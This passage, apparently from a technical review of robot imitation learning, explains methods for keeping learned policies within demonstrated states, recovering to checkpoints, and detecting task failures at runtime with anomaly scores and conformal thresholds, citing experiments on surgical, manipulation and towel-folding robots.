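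But Wu and colleagues measured recoverability and didn't compare the states with the training data. Q can be low in a familiar state if too little time remains, or high in an unfamiliar one if the policy happens to extrapolate well, as the microgrid controller did. The runs with matched errors probably also left the expert's usual path, and the policy recovered in most of them. One could measure how far each saved state lies from the nearest demonstration and check whether the attacked runs ended up further away than the others.

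The experiment also covers only one type of patch, inserted digitally at a fixed place in the image. A printed patch would appear to change size and shape as the camera moved. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2024) reports that patches raised failure rates by up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot. A weaker patch might also leave less damage behind, but Wu and colleagues tested only in simulation.

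## Estimating the demonstrator's support and returning to it

If a robot can detect that it is leaving the states its demonstrator visited, it may be able to turn back while its learned policy still works. To do this, it needs an estimate of which states are familiar and a way to move towards them. ALVINN already had such an estimate in the early 1990s. Moving back to familiar states is often harder than recognising them, and sometimes it's impossible.

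### Familiarity as reconstruction

In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau added 960 outputs to his driving network, one for each pixel of the camera image, and trained the network to reproduce the image on them as well as to steer. The image had to pass through a handful of hidden units, which could encode only features that were common in training, such as road edges and lane markings. When the road had a different number of lanes than in training, the reconstruction was poor.

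He scored it by the correlation between the image I and its reconstruction R:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I·R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I σ_R)

The means and standard deviations run over the pixels. A reconstruction with the right shapes but the wrong overall brightness still scores well.

On a quarter-mile drive, the reconstruction error, 1 − ρ, had a correlation of 0.92 with the network's steering error. Partway along, the road changed from one lane to two, which increased both errors, so that change may account for some of the correlation.

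The system drove faster when the reconstruction was good. It also ran networks for different road types in parallel and steered with the one that had the best reconstruction. The van drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Because the score doesn't depend on comparing networks, it could also show that none of them suited the road.

Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. Even under those conditions, a network can accurately reconstruct an input outside the support. Suppose a network with one linear hidden unit trains on pairs (x, 2x), with x between −0.3 and 0.3. It can learn to reproduce every point on the line y = 2x, including (0.8, 1.6), which is far outside the data. It would reconstruct (0.2, −0.1) as (0, 0), even though (0.2, −0.1) is much closer to the data than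 (0.8, 1.6) is.

### Treating unvisited states as suspect

In *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) estimated the support more directly and used it as a safety constraint. (This is a different Lee from the one in the rally-car study.) One of their motivating examples is surgery. It is hard to write a rule for how much tension tissue can take, particularly if the robot sees it only through an endoscope, but a skilled surgeon's demonstrations stay within the limit.

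They assume that the demonstrator, whom they call the supervisor, never enters an unsafe state, so every state in the supervisor's support is safe. A state outside the support may or may not be safe, since the supervisor may have had no reason to go there. For example, the lane-keeping car might be safe at 0.5 m, but it would avoid that position if it had to stay within the support.

The assumption can also be too permissive. If a demonstration includes a near miss, that becomes part of the "safe" set. A state may also be safe only if the right action follows, and the clone may not have learned that action. The state description also has to include whatever matters for safety. For example, an offset of 0.2 m is harmless if the car is drifting inwards, but less so if it is moving outwards fast.

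To estimate the support from a finite log, Lee and colleagues look for a small region that contains a chosen share α of the supervisor's states. Setting α slightly below 1 keeps a few outliers from enlarging the region, but it can also exclude a short stage of a task. Suppose every demonstration starts in one region and spends the next 100 steps in another. The starting states make up only about 1% of the log, so the smallest region that contains 95% of the log can leave them all out, and the robot would then start outside its estimated support.

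One solution is to estimate the demonstrator's support separately at each time step. This works best when the demonstrations proceed at the same pace. Otherwise, it may need up to T times as much data for a task of T steps.

Each estimate is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single kind. Its function g is positive inside the estimated support and negative outside. With the Gaussian kernel used here, g(x) is a weighted sum of the similarities exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) between x and recorded states xᵢ, minus a threshold. A setting called ν limits the share of recorded states that may fall outside the boundary. In the simulation, ν was 0.05, so the method could treat up to about 5% of the supervisor's own states as suspect.

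### Recovery without a model of the dynamics

The robot uses its learned policy as long as

g(x) > λ‖u‖

where u is the action the policy proposes and λ is the most that g can change per unit of action. Otherwise a recovery policy takes over. Lee and colleagues assume that the system comes to rest after every action and that the state changes by at most K‖u‖. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, λ = LK is large enough.

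The recovery policy has no model of how actions change the state, so it finds a direction by trying one:

1. It applies a very small random action and checks whether g has risen.
2. If g has not risen, it reverses the direction.
3. It takes a larger step in the chosen direction, but one still too small to cross the boundary.
4. It repeats this until the learned policy's proposed action passes the test again.

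For the lane-keeping car, let g(x) = 0.3 − |x|, the distance to the edge of the logged range, and let the controller act every 0.1 seconds, so that λ = 0.1. At 0.27 m, g is 0.03, but the clone's command of −0.54 m/s requires g to be more than 0.054, so the recovery policy takes over. It might first nudge the car right at 0.02 m/s, to 0.272 m. Because this lowers g, it then moves the car left at 0.28 m/s, to 0.244 m. There g is 0.056 and the clone's command requires only 0.049, so the clone resumes control.

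The clone's original command was correct in this example. The test uses only the size of a command, not its direction, so it blocks the clone everywhere beyond 0.25 m, even when the clone is steering back to the centre. This makes the method cautious and slow, but it works without knowing which way an action will move the system.

As the robot approaches the boundary, the permitted steps shrink towards zero, so in the worst case it stops. Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never enters an unsafe state if it starts inside the estimated support, the estimate contains no unsafe states, and the limits K and L hold. However, the proof treats the estimates for consecutive time steps as the same function. If each step has its own estimate, a state can be inside one and outside the next, so the published argument covers only a single fixed estimate.

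### Fewer collisions, more unfinished tasks

In the first experiment, a simulated arm had to push a cylinder to a target without touching two forbidden regions. The supervisor was an algorithm that avoided these regions, and the robot had no information about them. Lee and colleagues compared the learned policy alone with the recovery method and with a policy that stopped near the boundary.

On average across different amounts of training data, the recovery method had 83% fewer collisions than the learned policy alone, but it completed only 65% as many tasks. The gap in completed tasks narrowed with more demonstrations. The average run lasted 1.50 seconds with recovery and 0.13 seconds without it. Stopping at the boundary prevented collisions about as well, but it left more tasks unfinished.

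In the second experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot followed a red line on a piece of gauze. The researchers recorded over 50 demonstrations on still gauze, using a controller that replayed fixed movements and never needed to make corrections. During testing, a moving platform shook the gauze. A run counted as a collision if the tool strayed more than 4 mm from the line, and as complete if the tool followed the line for at least 40 mm without a collision.

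| Outcome | Learned policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 24% | 52% |
| Stopped early | 0% | 36% |
| Collided | 76% | 12% |

The learned policy had no corrections to copy when the platform moved, so the recovery policy had to find them by trial and error. The estimated support indicated whether each attempt had helped. The safety proof doesn't apply here because the platform could move the gauze even when the robot did nothing. The remaining 12% of collisions are consistent with that.

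Both tasks used compact descriptions of the state. In the simulation, the researchers removed the joint angles because irrelevant features greatly increased the data needed to estimate the support. For the surgical robot, software reduced each camera image to positions and distances. Lee and colleagues say their estimator can perform poorly on raw images.

### Why checking the next step isn't enough

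Their method only has to check one action at a time, because a robot that comes to rest can always stay where it is. A car at speed or a hopping robot can't do this. Its current state and next action may both be similar to those in the data, but every path from there may still lead to states unlike any in the data.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, constructed an example in which looking several steps ahead doesn't help either. Here is a small version. An agent stands at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −3 to 3, and earns a reward for moving right. The data contain eight equal parts:

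- Three parts are single steps left, from 0, −1 and −2.
- Three parts are single steps right, from 0, 1 and 2.
- One part is staying still at −3.
- One part comes from position 3, spread evenly over 100 different actions, each with a probability of 1/800.

Suppose a planner looks three steps ahead and accepts only actions with a probability of at least 1/8. It accepts the path from 0 to 3 because each of the three moves is common enough, and prefers it because of the reward. After the first move, the data contain no example of turning back. At 3, no action has a probability above 1/800. If the agent had gone left, it could have stayed at −3 forever, since staying there has a probability of 1/8.

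A planner that looked four steps ahead would avoid this trap but would fail in a longer corridor. Kang and colleagues proved that such an example exists for every planning horizon, even if the planner is given the exact data distribution and the exact effect of every action.

### Lyapunov density models

Kang and colleagues' solution borrows from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system will stay near a resting point. Such a function works like a measure of energy that the controller can always keep from rising. Their version measures how unfamiliar a state is instead of its energy.

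Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, and let f(s, a) be the next state. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G that satisfies two conditions for every s and a:

1. Some next action a′ exists for which G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

Suppose the agent starts with an action for which G ≤ −log c. The first condition guarantees that it can always choose a next action with G ≤ −log c, and the second guarantees that every such action has P ≥ c. The agent therefore stays where the data density is at least c as long as it keeps choosing such actions.

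The least restrictive function of this kind is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over future actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ]

This is the worst unfamiliarity the agent will meet if it acts as well as possible from now on. In the corridor, it is log 8 (about 2.1) for moving left from 0 and log 800 (about 6.7) for moving right. A limit of log 8 therefore rules out the first step into the trap.

To compute G, one starts with −log P and repeatedly applies

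G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) }

Each pass accounts for one more future step. In the corridor, three passes raise the value for moving right from 2.1 to 6.7. For realistic problems, Kang and colleagues train neural networks to approximate G from recorded transitions, so they don't need the equations of motion.

The source of the data affects how much of the familiar region an agent can remain in. Kang and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards unless a controller holds it back. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, the system could be kept within only a very small part of the region where the data was densest. When the data came from a noisy controller that stabilised the system, it could be kept within most of that region. Skilled demonstrations can therefore be valuable for this purpose even though, as with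 behaviour cloning, they may cover few states.

### What errors do to the guarantee

The guarantee assumes a perfect G. In practice the density estimate has some error, and so does the network that approximates G. Training may also discount the future by a factor γ below 1 at each step. Let ε_p be the largest error in the estimated log density and ε the average error in fitting G. Let R be the largest factor by which the density can rise along any path. For discrete states and actions, and after enough training passes, Kang and colleagues show that actions exist for which

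log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ log c − γ⁻ᵗRε·exp(ε_p)/(c(1 − γ)) − ε_p

Because the bound divides by c, fitting errors weaken the guarantee more when the permitted density is low. Discounting weakens it even if both errors are zero. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.002 after 100 steps and to around 10⁻¹⁵² after 500, which is too small to be useful. If the system settles within a limited time, one can train without discounting, which keeps the bound from worsening over time.

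Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and a model of a patient's blood glucose. A planner chose actions using a learned dynamics model, and G limited which actions it could consider. This worked better on all three tasks than limiting the density at each step, and better than avoiding actions on which several learned models disagreed. Planning without any limit rarely succeeded.

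The choice of limit mattered a lot. The hopping robot fell over when the limit was too loose, and when it was too strict, the robot stayed within the data by standing still and didn't reach its target. The researchers also assigned a low density by hand to states in which the hopper or the lander had failed, so on those tasks G also contained some direct information about failure.

### When a blank image looks familiar

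The three systems had between 2 and 12 state variables. A camera image has thousands, and estimates of density can go badly wrong there.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained generative models on one set of images and measured the density the models assigned to another. The table gives results in bits per dimension for Glow, a model that computes density exactly. A lower number means a higher density.

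| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

The model gave the unfamiliar images a higher density in both cases. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value makes the density of a typical house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't help. A model trained on house numbers didn't give a higher density to images of animals and vehicles.

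Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the higher density of house numbers to the spread of their pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie in the middle of the CIFAR-10 data. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images whatever the model's parameters. Fading images towards grey also raised their density.

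The middle of a distribution can have a high density and still contain almost no data. If 3,072 independent numbers each follow a standard normal distribution, their joint density is highest when all of them are zero. But a typical sample lies about 55 units from that point, because there is far more volume farther out.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore test whether an input's density is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high density is also suspicious. They report that this works in several of the difficult cases.

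The 2018 result is a problem for a robot that uses density to decide whether its view is familiar. The CIFAR-10 model assigned images of a single colour 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher density than it assigned any real photographs. If a robot's density model had the same flaw, a covered lens could be rated more familiar than the road. The error ε_p in the bound for Lyapunov density models would then be so large that the bound would be useless.

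### Low density is not absence of support

Density estimates are also an indirect way to find the edge of the support, because a state can have low density and still be inside it. The starting states of a long task are an example.

Glow, like many generative models, gives every possible image a positive density, so no image is outside its support. Kang and colleagues prove their guarantee for the region where the density is at least c, rather than for the support itself.

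Density also depends on how one measures the state. If the car's offsets are spread evenly over ±0.3 m, their density is about 1.67 per metre, or 0.0167 per centimetre. Changing units doesn't affect the ranking of states by density, but switching to a nonlinear scale, such as the cube of the offset, can. The support contains the same physical states on any of these scales.

### Rewinding to a checkpoint

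*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) returns a robot arm to one of a few checkpoints chosen from the demonstrations, without estimating the density of all possible images. It needs no further training, unlike the recovery adapter for patch attacks.

The preparation takes place before the robot starts work:

1. A vision-language model, in this case Gemini 3.1 Pro, watches a video of each demonstration and lists the moments at which the robot has clearly completed a stage, such as just after it has grasped an object.
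2. The robot's own policy network converts the image and sensor readings at each of these moments into a list of 512 numbers.
3. For each checkpoint, a program keeps the list from the most typical demonstration as a template.

Keeping a real example rather than an average matters when people do the task in different ways, because the robot may not be able to carry out an average of two ways. On a simulated fridge-closing task, using the average lowered success from 70% to 62%.

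While the robot works, the method compares the robot's current view with every template. When the match with one template has stopped improving for more than 30 steps (one second), the robot has probably passed that checkpoint. The method then stores the joint positions from the moment of the best match. If someone undoes part of the task, an earlier checkpoint can become the best match again and replace the later one.

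The policy plans several actions ahead and updates the plan at every step. The alarm reports a failure when consecutive plans differ by more than a conformal threshold set on successful runs. The arm then moves straight back to the stored joint positions, the program deletes the old plan, and the policy starts again from that position.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with two arms, such as putting a hammer in a drawer and closing it. The policy had learned from 50 demonstrations, and each task had 20 test runs per condition. In the disturbed runs, a person interfered until part of the task had visibly failed. The researchers also replaced the alarm and the choice of destination separately:

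| Method | Average success, undisturbed | Average success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| A different alarm, same checkpoints | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Same alarm, return only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The choice of where to return the robot made by far the biggest difference. When the robot went back only far enough to stop the alarm, it was still on the path that had led to the failure, and it did hardly better than with the policy alone. This may also help explain why moving an arm back to its position before a disturbance did so little for most policies in LIBERO-Pro2.0.

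The weakest result was in towel folding, where success in disturbed runs reached only 55%. The policy's plans for soft cloth change a lot even when nothing is wrong, which makes real failures harder to recognise, and the alarm caught only half of them. In three simulated tasks, average success rose from 56.7% to 73.3%. The researchers had picked tasks that the policy already succeeded at fairly often, because returning to a good state doesn't help a policy that can't continue from it.

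### When there is no way back

Rewind-IL returns the arm to its earlier position, but not the objects. If a cup has rolled to another part of the table, the policy must be able to pick it up from there. The disturbances in the experiment included nudged objects and reopened drawers, which the robot could fix by repeating a step.

The direct route back also has to be clear, as it was in all of these tasks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered space the arm could retrace its recent movements or use a motion planner. Neither would help if the arm were jammed or the object had fallen out of reach. Moving the arm can't undo a spill or a broken glass, and a robot that is already falling can't go back.

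The method doesn't check whether the task can still continue given the state of the objects, and Zheng and colleagues leave this for future work. It also doesn't limit how many times the robot can return to the checkpoint. After breaking a glass, the robot could keep going back and reaching for a glass that is no longer there.

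## Monitoring robot policies without examples of failure

Rewinding to a checkpoint helps only if an alarm goes off in time. A runtime monitor scores a controller's inputs or actions during operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers seldom have enough recorded failures to train a monitor on, because failures can damage the robot and there are too many kinds to record, so monitors often learn from successful runs alone. Such a monitor can measure how unusual a situation is, but an operator needs to know whether the robot is about to fail.

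### Handing over when the network is uncertain

In the rally-car study, Lee and colleagues used the network's estimated uncertainty to decide when a conventional controller should take over. This controller repeatedly planned ahead with a model of the car's motion, which takes more computation than running the network.

The uncertainty estimate has two parts. The first uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's connections. The program feeds the same image through the network many times, with a different selection switched off each time, and measures how much the steering commands vary. They tend to vary less for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. This variation is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

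The second part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the observations. The network outputs a variance σ² along with its command μ, and training minimises

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

where y is the expert's command. For a given squared error, this loss is lowest when σ² equals that error, so the network learns to predict how wrong it usually is. It learns this from familiar data, so the prediction may itself be wrong on an unfamiliar input.

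To choose the threshold, the researchers tried random values, kept the ones that earned the most reward, and drew new values from around those. A threshold of zero would have handed over control immediately and nearly always succeeded, so the reward included one point for every step the network stayed in control, plus a large bonus for completing the task.

In the cart and car tests mentioned earlier, the mass of a cart balancing a pole dropped from 1.0 to as little as 0.1, and the car approached an unfamiliar obstacle at 5 m/s. The learned thresholds let the expert controller take over in time to keep the pole from falling and avoid the obstacle, but Lee and colleagues say that the car's uncertainty rose far later than would be ideal. At that speed, the car travels another metre for every 0.2 seconds of delay. When they added new objects to colour images of the cart, the uncertainty depended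 so strongly on the object's colour that they switched to greyscale.

This method does need examples of disturbances, because every trial of a threshold includes one. A threshold tuned on a lighter cart may not work when a wheel sticks.

### Turning each moment into a score

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025; a different Xu from the one behind the patch attack) introduced FAIL-Detect, a framework that needs no examples of failure. It turns each moment of a run into a single number and compares that number with a threshold set on successful runs. A list of known failures wouldn't be enough, because even one policy can fail in many ways. In one of the paper's examples, a policy for putting a square nut on a peg dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted in several ways, or never picked it up.

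They compared nine scores from four families:

| Family | What produces a high score | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Density | An observation that is unlikely under a model of the demonstrations | lopO, logpZO |
| Second-order | High uncertainty about the parameters of a predicted distribution | NatPN, DER |
| One-class | A mismatch that training made small on successful data | RND, CFM |
| Post hoc | Jerky planned movements, a long distance to the nearest cluster of demonstration data, or plans that disagree | SPARC, PCA-kmeans, STAC |

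The most successful, logpZO, uses a flow model, which gradually transforms observations into random noise. An observation here consists of image features and the robot's own sensor readings, 274 numbers in the nut task. The method works as follows:

1. A program pairs recorded observations O with random noise Z from a standard normal distribution. At points along the straight line from O to Z, a network f learns to predict the direction Z − O.
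2. During operation, the program starts from a new observation and follows the predicted direction to obtain an estimate of the noise, Ẑ.
3. The score is ‖Ẑ‖², the squared distance of that estimate from zero.

If the lane-keeping car's recorded offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the exact flow multiplies every offset by 10. An offset of 0.1 m becomes 1 and scores 1, while an offset of 0.8 m becomes 8 and scores 64.

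The related score lopO estimates the density of the observation itself. This also requires calculating how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space, which is difficult in hundreds of dimensions. Density estimates for images can also be badly misleading, as the blank images showed.

In the paper's appendix, the second step of logpZO is a single jump, Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), which changes what the score measures. At the start of the line, the network's only input is O. If the noise Z is independent of O, as is usual in training such models, its average is zero whatever O is, so the best prediction of Z − O is −O. A well-trained network therefore gives a Ẑ close to zero for any familiar observation. A high score means that the network failed to reproduce its own input, much as in Pomerleau's reconstruction test. A network that output exactly −O for every input would give even the car at 0.8 m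 a score of zero, so the single-jump version can detect unfamiliar observations only if the network extrapolates badly.

Random network distillation (RND) relies on bad extrapolation openly:

1. A program creates a network with random parameters and never changes them.
2. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations and actions from successful demonstrations.
3. During operation, the score is the squared difference between the two outputs.

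The random network's outputs have no meaning, and the second network has learned to match them only on familiar data. Suppose that, for the lane-keeping car, the random network computes sin(5x) and the second network has learned 5x − 125x³/6. The two differ by at most 0.06 within the logged range of ±0.3 m, so the score, which is the squared difference, is at most 0.0036. At 0.8 m they differ by 5.9, and the score is about 35.

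### Setting the threshold on successful runs

A score of 35 is useful only if there is a threshold to compare it with. Conformal calibration provides one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use the simplest version. They record N successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these N numbers. For a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

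k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, (N + 1)(1 − α) is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest maximum. Only one of the 50 recorded runs went above it.

The guarantee assumes that the recorded runs and the next successful run are exchangeable, which means shuffling them wouldn't change the probabilities. The new run's maximum is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. If the engineer had chosen the 48th smallest, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the limit.

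This limit is an average over possible sets of recorded runs. If the runs are independent and no scores are tied, about 28% of sets of 50 would produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 3% would produce a threshold with a rate above 10%. An engineer who calibrates once can't tell whether their set produced a threshold that exceeds the limit.

Exchangeability fails if the lighting changes, the gripper wears out, someone retrains the policy, or an attacker chooses the inputs. Detectors of novel images lost most of their effectiveness under such attacks.

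The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures either. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would satisfy it but catch only 5% of failures. When failures are rare, false alarms can also outnumber them even if the false-alarm rate is low. If a policy succeeds in 98% of runs and the false-alarm rate is 5%, 1,000 runs will contain about 20 failures and 49 false alarms.

### A threshold that changes during the task

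Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when the robot grasps an object. A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most variable stage, so it can miss problems in the calmer ones. Xu and colleagues therefore use a band that varies with time. They divide the successful runs into two groups. The first gives the average score μ_t at each time t, and a typical spread s_t. For each run in the second group, the program finds the largest deviation from that average:

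D = max over t of (score_t − μ_t)/s_t

(The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, but an upper limit requires the order used here.) The conformal threshold for D is h, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds μ_t + h·s_t.

Suppose the average score is 1 while the arm approaches an object and 5 while it grasps it, with spreads of 0.5 and 1. If h is 2, the limit is 2 during the approach and 7 during the grasp. A score of 4 during the approach raises an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 7. Because each run still contributes a single number D, the earlier ranking argument still applies.

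The band works best if successful runs proceed at a similar pace. If a robot reaches the object early, its score during the grasp is compared with the limit for the approach.

Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% also requires at least 19 runs in the second group. With fewer, even using the highest recorded value can't guarantee that limit. Xu and colleagues had hundreds of runs in simulation, but in one of their hardware tests only 12 runs set the width of the band. Using the highest of 12 values guarantees a false-alarm rate of no more than 1/13, or 7.7%.

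### How well the scores found failures

In simulation, Xu and colleagues used four robomimic tasks: putting a nut on a peg, moving a can, hanging up a tool, and passing a hammer between two arms. They ran each task under ordinary conditions and with a camera that shifted upwards by 10 cm during the run, as if someone had bumped it. The shift reduced one policy's success rate from 77% to 53% when hanging up the tool and from 98% to 84% when moving the can. For this policy, they tested the monitors on 1,000 ordinary runs and 2,000 runs with the shifted camera per task. They set all the thresholds using ordinary successful runs.

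Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so random guessing gives 50%. With the best score in each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an engineer wouldn't know in advance which score would do best on a new task.

The main competing method was STAC, which checks whether a policy's successive plans agree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents it as a detector of erratic behaviour and pairs it with a vision-language model that checks for a lack of progress. At each planning step, STAC samples a batch of plans, 256 in these tests, and compares them with the previous batch over the period that both cover. If the earlier plans reach left and the new ones reach right, the distance between the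 batches is large. STAC adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a constant threshold. Rewind-IL's alarm also relies on disagreement between plans.

Across 16 comparisons (eight settings, each with two measures of accuracy), the score logpZO ranked in the top three 11 times, RND 10 times and STAC 9 times. STAC came first in four comparisons. The paper reports that logpZO came first in nine comparisons in one place and ten in another.

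The difference in speed was clearer. STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished. It also needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, so the researchers left it out of the hardware tests. They also left out Agia's vision-language model to keep the comparison as close to real time as possible.

Much of STAC's delay in detecting failures came from its constant threshold. On the nut task, successful runs took an average of 151 steps, while STAC took an average of 352 to detect a failure. When Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with their time-varying band, STAC's average detection time fell to 119 steps and its weighted accuracy rose from 38% to 76%.

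The paper's weighted accuracy can be misleading because it weights the detection rate for failures by the share of runs that succeed. The policy succeeded in 90% of ordinary nut runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have a weighted accuracy of 90%. The balanced figures are a better guide to whether a monitor is useful.

### The towel that was unfamiliar but folded

The hardware tests show why even a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would often wrongly predict failure. A two-armed robot had to fold a red towel twice and push it to a corner of the table. When the towel started flat, one policy succeeded in 96% of 50 runs. The researchers then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it. No demonstration included the spatula, and fewer than about 15% started with a crumpled towel. The policy still succeeded in 58% of 50 runs.

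A detector that raised an alarm in every run with the spatula and in no others would catch 21 of the 23 failures, but it would also stop 29 of the 77 successful runs. It would miss the two failures that began with an ordinary flat towel. In a second task, the robot had to lift a fallen cup and wipe up the spill. Another policy failed in 18% of runs with familiar towels and in 48% of runs with a green towel unlike any in its training data.

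A score that changes during the run can do better than this imaginary detector, because a run that starts normally may reach an unusual state when something goes wrong. In examples from Xu and colleagues, the score for the nut task jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper. In a towel run, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold, and the alarm went off when the second fold failed. Some demonstrations included recoveries from such disturbances, so the policy could sometimes still finish the task.

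When the hardware tests began in unfamiliar conditions, thresholds set from ordinary runs often marked nearly every run as a failure. The researchers also tried setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions, but this requires an engineer to know about those conditions and collect successful runs in them first. They suggest that some of the false alarms may be reasonable because the successful runs were often slow or jerky, though that depends on whether the operator cares how the robot folds the towel.

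The scores also sometimes relied on simple information such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images. A monitor like that could miss a failure in which the gripper closes normally on the wrong object.

### Adding the policy's intentions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unusual and the policy's planned actions are uncertain. An unfamiliar object, such as a blue spatula, therefore does not trigger an alarm if the policy's planned actions remain certain.

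The observation score uses RND on the image features that the policy computes. The action score, called action-chunk entropy, uses a batch of plans for the same observation. For each future step, the program divides the possible gripper positions into bins and measures how widely the plans spread over them.

Entropy is useful here because a confident policy may have several good options. If half the plans pass an obstacle at −1 and half at +1, their variance is 1, but their entropy is only 1 bit because they occupy two bins. If the plans are instead spread evenly over ten bins between −1 and +1, the variance falls to about 0.33 while the entropy rises to 3.3 bits, so variance would make the less certain policy look more certain.

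FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window, so one odd camera frame is less likely to cause an alarm. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over the whole run, as STAC does, identifies failures largely because failed runs last longer. A monitor that does this can be accurate but give little warning before a failure.

FIPER was tested on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. In failed runs, it raised the alarm after 30% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. Its lead in accuracy varied by task; it reached 96% on the chair task but was level with logpZO on sorting blocks, at 66% and 67%.

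The choice of rule and threshold had a large effect:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Set separately at each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Set separately at each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

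The headline figures come from the second row, where more than a third of successful runs raised an alarm. The paper proves a limit on false alarms for the band and the constant threshold, but not for thresholds set separately at each step, because those give a run many chances to raise a false alarm. With 20 independent steps and a 5% chance of an alarm at each, 64% of successful runs would raise at least one. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower. The proof also covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, but these tests included unfamiliar ones.

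Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type for every method, including the rival ones, based on its results on the same five tasks. This makes the comparison fairly even, but all the figures may be higher than an engineer would get on a new task.

### Asking whether the anomaly matters

Someone walking past in the background may make an image unusual without affecting the task. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) handles such cases by showing the anomaly to a vision-language model. Its monitor, FIDeL, first divides each demonstration image into patches and stores the average features of every patch at every moment. It then compares a new image with each stored moment, using optimal transport to match the two sets of patches with the smallest total difference. The lowest total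 across all stored moments is the anomaly score.

The best match also indicates which stage of the task the robot has reached. FIDeL uses the threshold for that stage regardless of elapsed time, so it tolerates slow runs better than FAIL-Detect's band does. Each patch has its own conformal limit, and FIDeL raises an alarm only when a chosen share of patches exceed their limits.

The vision-language model, Qwen 2.5, then receives a description of the task, the current image, a matching image from a demonstration, and a map of the most unusual areas. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure. The filter can only cancel alarms, so it never adds false ones, but Rolland and colleagues found that it cancelled correct alarms in a small number of cases.

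Tests of the anomaly score covered ten tasks that people performed by remote control, with staged anomalies such as a spilled cup, and a soldering task that a learned policy performed. On the ten tasks, the score's AUROC was 70.5%, compared with 65.2% for logpZO. On soldering, the score reached 86.7%, logpZO 82.6%, and STAC only 53.6%, hardly better than chance. STAC uses only planned actions, so it can miss problems that are visible in the image but don't affect the plan.

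Without the filter, the share of normal soldering images that FIDeL passed fell by 23 percentage points when harmless anomalies were counted as normal. With the filter, FIDeL caught 85.8% of failure images and passed 74.8% of the rest. A robot takes many images per run, so false alarms on a quarter of normal images could still interrupt it often. The filter also takes a lot of computation, and too many alarms would slow it down.

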